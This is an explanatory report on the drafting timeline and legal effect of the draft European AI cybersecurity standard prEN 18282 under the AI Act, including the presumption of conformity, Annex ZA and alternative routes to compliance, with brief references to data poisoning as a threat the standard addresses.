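Some of the same people worked on these texts. Software Improvement Group describes van der Veer as an author for ISO/IEC 27090 and co-editor of prEN 18282. OWASP credits Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug with comparing the Exchange with various standards. On its page about the CEN-CENELEC draft, StandICT.eu lists her as "convenor", the usual title for the head of a working group, without naming the group. Because the projects shared contributors, a passage could have reached WG 5 directly from the Exchange, through the ISO/IEC committee, or both.

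A reader who buys the draft could narrow this down by comparing clause 10 with earlier versions of the Exchange, since GitHub records the date of every change to the Exchange's source files. A passage that matches a version from before October 2024, when the European project formally began, is more likely to have come from OWASP than one that matches only the current version. An early match would not prove this, though, because van der Veer was already in WG 5 by then.

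## The drafting timeline and the presumption of conformity

WG 5 was already working on AI security when prEN 18282 became a formal project in autumn 2024. The CEN-CENELEC project record on DIN's website lists a start date of 2 October. A second CEN-CENELEC record, for the German edition, has the same work item number but lists 5 November. The AI standards as a whole were already late by then, and CEN and CENELEC had told the European Commission about significant delays in September.

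### From the 2025 consultation to the 2026 enquiry

The consultation that van der Veer reported to OWASP's board opened on 7 February 2025, and he expected the results on 7 March. It may have been connected with the Commission's review of all JTC 21's drafts that February, since he named the Commission as one of the bodies consulted. The public enquiry was separate and began 15 months later.

The European Commission found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and the way they fit together. It did not single out WG 5's text. The reviewers used a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under this checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product, not the manufacturer's competence or resources. It should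 also avoid interpreting the law or repeating it unsuitably.

WG 5's text of February 2025 is not public, so outsiders cannot compare it with the 2026 draft. The project record that starts in October 2024 gives a scope that covers AI systems in general, is "primarily intended" for organisations that market high-risk ones, and does not list any attacks. The scope in the May 2026 draft is limited to high-risk systems, repeats the attacks and measures in Article 15(5), and includes a promise of objective criteria. The project record does not date its wording, but if that wording is from before the review, WG 5 later tied the standard much more closely to the Act, which would fit the Commission's complaints about scope and detail.

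The schedule was unrealistic by the summer of 2025. On 23 June, the European Commission asked for all the finished standards by 31 August. prEN 18282 was due to go to public enquiry on 27 August, so even if it had been on time, it would have reached that stage only four days before the deadline for the final text. CEN-CENELEC submitted the draft on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late.

In Germany, DIN published the draft on 15 May and took comments until 15 July, according to its CEN-CENELEC listing. OWASP's reviewers worked on the draft the same summer. The public project records do not include the result of the enquiry, and the newest version they list is the May 2026 draft. CEN and CENELEC forecast publication on 12 January 2027.

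### The steps that remain

WG 5 has to address the comments and revise the text. The national bodies would usually hold a formal vote next, but CEN and CENELEC can probably skip it. In October 2025 their technical boards adopted exceptional measures for the AI standards, according to the online reference site Longterm Wiki, which summarizes their announcement. The measures allow a standard to go straight to publication if the vote at the end of the enquiry is positive. They apply to work under the Commission's AI requests, which includes prEN 18282.

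National bodies voted on the May draft, but without a formal vote they would not vote on the text as revised by WG 5. They would have to rely on WG 5 to handle their comments properly. The measures were meant to deliver the standards by the end of 2026, but prEN 18282 is forecast to arrive 12 days later.

EN 18286, on quality management systems for AI providers, is the best guide to the rest of the process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication as the first standard to support the AI Act. It had entered public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. The later dates below come from *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation. The entry identifies the Official Journal decision as Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

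| Step | EN 18286 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of public enquiry | 30 October 2025 | 7 May 2026 |
| Adoption | 12 July 2026 | Not yet |
| Publication | July 2026 | Forecast for 12 January 2027 |
| Citation in effect | 14 October 2026 | Not yet |

EN 18286 took about eight and a half months from the start of the enquiry to adoption, and the Commission cited it three months later. At that pace, prEN 18282 would be adopted in mid-January 2027, close to the forecast, and cited in April. This is only a rough guide, because a cybersecurity standard has to specify technical tests as well as company procedures, and the Commission may take longer to assess them.

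A longer delay could also cause a legal problem, because the Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, less than seven weeks after the forecast publication date. If CEN and CENELEC missed the expiry date too, the Commission might have to extend or replace the request before it could cite the standard.

### How a standard gets its legal effect

The presumption of conformity comes from Article 40 of the AI Act and begins when the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal. A provider that follows only part of a cited standard gets the presumption for the requirements which that part covers.

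Before citing a standard, the Commission has to check it against the Act and the standardisation request. For the AI standards, it plans to use its own staff in the AI Office, with help from its Joint Research Centre, instead of the outside consultants it sometimes hires. It will use the same checklist as in February 2025.

The EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 ruling in a dispute over building materials. It held that the Commission must monitor the development of these standards in detail and confirm that the final drafts comply. The Commission has since moved citations of harmonised standards from the C series of the Official Journal, which contains communications, to the L series, which contains legislation. Corporate Europe Observatory relied on the ruling in the complaint that led to the Ombudsman case. The Commission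 considers a standard part of EU law only once it is cited in the Official Journal, so prEN 18282 has no legal effect yet.

Even after a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection if it thinks the standard falls short of the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

The limits of the presumption depend largely on Annex ZA, a table of about three pages near the end of the draft. The Commission requires every harmonised standard to include such an annex, which must link each relevant clause to the legal requirement it supports and list any requirements that the standard covers only in part or not at all. For example, the annex might link subclause 10.1 to the words on data poisoning in Article 15(5). If it left out model flaws, a provider could follow the whole standard and still get no presumption of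 conformity on them.

CEN and CENELEC must also report in Annex ZA and the foreword where their definitions differ from the Act's, and the Act's definitions prevail. In the draft, they copy the Act's definition of an AI system but change "may" to "can", and they do not mention this in the foreword. The difference is trivial, but the Commission's reviewers could ask them to record it.

### One provider in three situations

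The rules were originally due to apply to the provider of the hiring tool from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the date to the availability of standards and other support, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set fixed dates instead. The obligations apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems in regulated products, such as medical devices.

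The provider must therefore comply from December 2027 even if the Commission has not cited a cybersecurity standard by then. If the tool is already on the market, however, the provider can keep selling it under the old rules until making a significant change to the design.

For now, the provider has only the draft. It can buy a copy and start listing its assets, vulnerabilities and threats, and most of that work will probably still be useful when the text changes. But the cover has a warning that the text may change without notice and should not be called a European Standard. A provider that advertised its tool as compliant with "EN 18282" would be claiming compliance with a standard that does not exist yet, and the draft gives no presumption of conformity.

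The second situation lasts from when CEN and CENELEC publish the standard until the Commission cites it. EN 18286 was in this situation from July to October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes the citation as expected later that year. BSI, the British standards body, nevertheless advertised EN 18286 in July as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act", three months before the presumption took effect. In this situation, the hiring tool's provider can rely on a stable text and use its test results as evidence of good practice, but it must itself show that this practice satisfies Article 15(5).

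Citation of the standard shifts the burden of argument from the provider to the national authority that enforces the Act. Suppose an applicant complains that the tool rewards an odd phrase, and the authority investigates. If the provider shows that it followed the clauses on data poisoning and testing, the authority has to start from the presumption that the tool meets the corresponding requirements. The authority can still find that the provider skipped a test and so did not conform to the standard, or show that the tool fails the legal requirement even though the provider followed every clause. The Commission told the Ombudsman that companies relying on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant", which overstates the protection.

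The standard also stays voluntary after citation. A provider can use other methods, but must then demonstrate compliance without the presumption of conformity.

The presumption covers only one paragraph of one article, so the provider still needs other JTC 21 standards, or its own evidence, for risk management, data governance, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. EN 18286 covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to cover technical documentation in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management, instead of requesting a separate standard for it.

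### Why biometric providers need the standards more

Under Article 43, the provider of the hiring tool assesses its own system, whether or not it uses harmonised standards. The same is true of nearly all the uses in Annex III.

Biometric systems are the exception. A company whose system identifies faces in a stadium crowd may choose to assess the system itself if it has applied harmonised standards for all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it may choose a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for such checks. If the standards do not exist, or the company has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body unless common specifications cover what is missing. A late prEN 18282 could therefore force the company to accept the cost and waiting time of an outside assessment, even if it has applied standards for everything except cybersecurity.

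Some manufacturers of products with built-in AI are in a similar position. EU product laws sometimes let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer may use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The standard may also be useful for machinery, which the Digital Omnibus moved out of the Act's main rules. Until AI standards for machinery are available, manufacturers can use the relevant AI Act standards to show that they meet the machinery law.

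### Other routes to a presumption

If the standard is late or inadequate, the Commission can write its own technical rules, called common specifications, under Article 41. One ground is that the standards bodies missed their deadline, which they did in August 2025. Common specifications also give a presumption of conformity, but they are harder to ignore than a standard because a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least as good.

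The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. It might issue guidance to fill gaps in the meantime. Guidance could help the hiring tool's provider understand the law, but it would not give a presumption of conformity.

A second route is certification under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, Regulation (EU) 2019/881. Article 42 of the AI Act presumes that certified systems meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15, but only as far as the certificate covers those requirements. Fabiano (2026), in *Qualified Cross-References as a Verification Method*, notes that this limited presumption differs from the way other product laws use the same certification framework, so a certificate may not have the same effect under each law. For instance, a certificate for the security of the hiring tool's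 servers would not cover invented records in its training data.

The third route is the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products with digital elements. It applies to hiring software that customers install, but usually not to a tool offered purely as an online service. A paragraph that the Digital Omnibus added to Article 42 deems a high-risk AI system to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and lawmakers repeated it to make it easier to find.

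A provider that takes this route still has to do AI-specific security work. It has to show in its declaration of conformity that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires, so it has to address data poisoning. Following prEN 18282 would be one way to do this, especially as the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to take account of the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements in the standard. The Cyber Resilience Act's own standards are also at an early stage. The first appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

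The OWASP AI Exchange offers none of these routes. It is not a European standard, so the Commission cannot cite it under Article 40, and its contributors can change it at any time. If WG 5 copied a page of the Exchange into the standard and the Commission cited that standard, a provider would get the presumption by following the standard, not the identical page on OWASP's website. The provider could still use the Exchange to choose its techniques and explain them in its documentation.

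ETSI EN 304 223, which contains baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, has a higher status because ETSI is a recognised standards body. But the Commission addressed its AI Act request only to CEN and CENELEC, and asked them to take ETSI's work into account. A European standard gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act unless the Commission has requested and cited it for that Act.

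### Flexible requirements and a reliable presumption

A presumption of conformity is most useful when a provider and an authority can agree on whether the provider has met the standard. The draft may make that difficult, since it allows alternative measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable. Two providers of hiring tools could follow the same clause, take very different precautions and both claim the presumption. If an authority rejected one provider's justification, it could conclude that the provider had not met the standard and therefore had no presumption. The provider would learn this only after putting the tool on the market.

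A fixed list of techniques would be easier to check, but it would become outdated. More than three years will pass between the start of the project in October 2024 and the date the rules first apply, and the list would stay in force until the standards bodies revised it and the Commission cited the new edition. A fixed list would also help attackers. If every provider had to use the same filter for suspicious records, an attacker trying to poison a hiring tool could practise against that filter first.

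The Commission's request calls for "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable, and for a range of technical options that providers can choose from according to their system's purpose. A standard can do both if it lets providers choose the technique but specifies how to judge the result. For example, one provider might filter its records and another might compare several models, but both would run the same test with invented hires.

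The pass mark is harder to set, because WG 5 cannot use one number for every high-risk system. A two-place rise for the favoured applicants might be tolerable in a list of 500 but decisive in a list of five, and a limit based on ranking would be meaningless for a system that reads X-rays. WG 5 could instead require each provider to set a limit before testing, justify it for the system's purpose and record the test in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. An authority could then dispute a limit without having to guess what the provider had done.

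The argument about ageing therefore supports leaving techniques open, but not letting providers decide after the test what counts as passing. The strictness of the draft's subclause on acceptance criteria will matter more for the presumption than the number of techniques in clause 10. The presumption will be weakest for providers that rely on alternative measures, because they will have to defend their reasons as well as their results.
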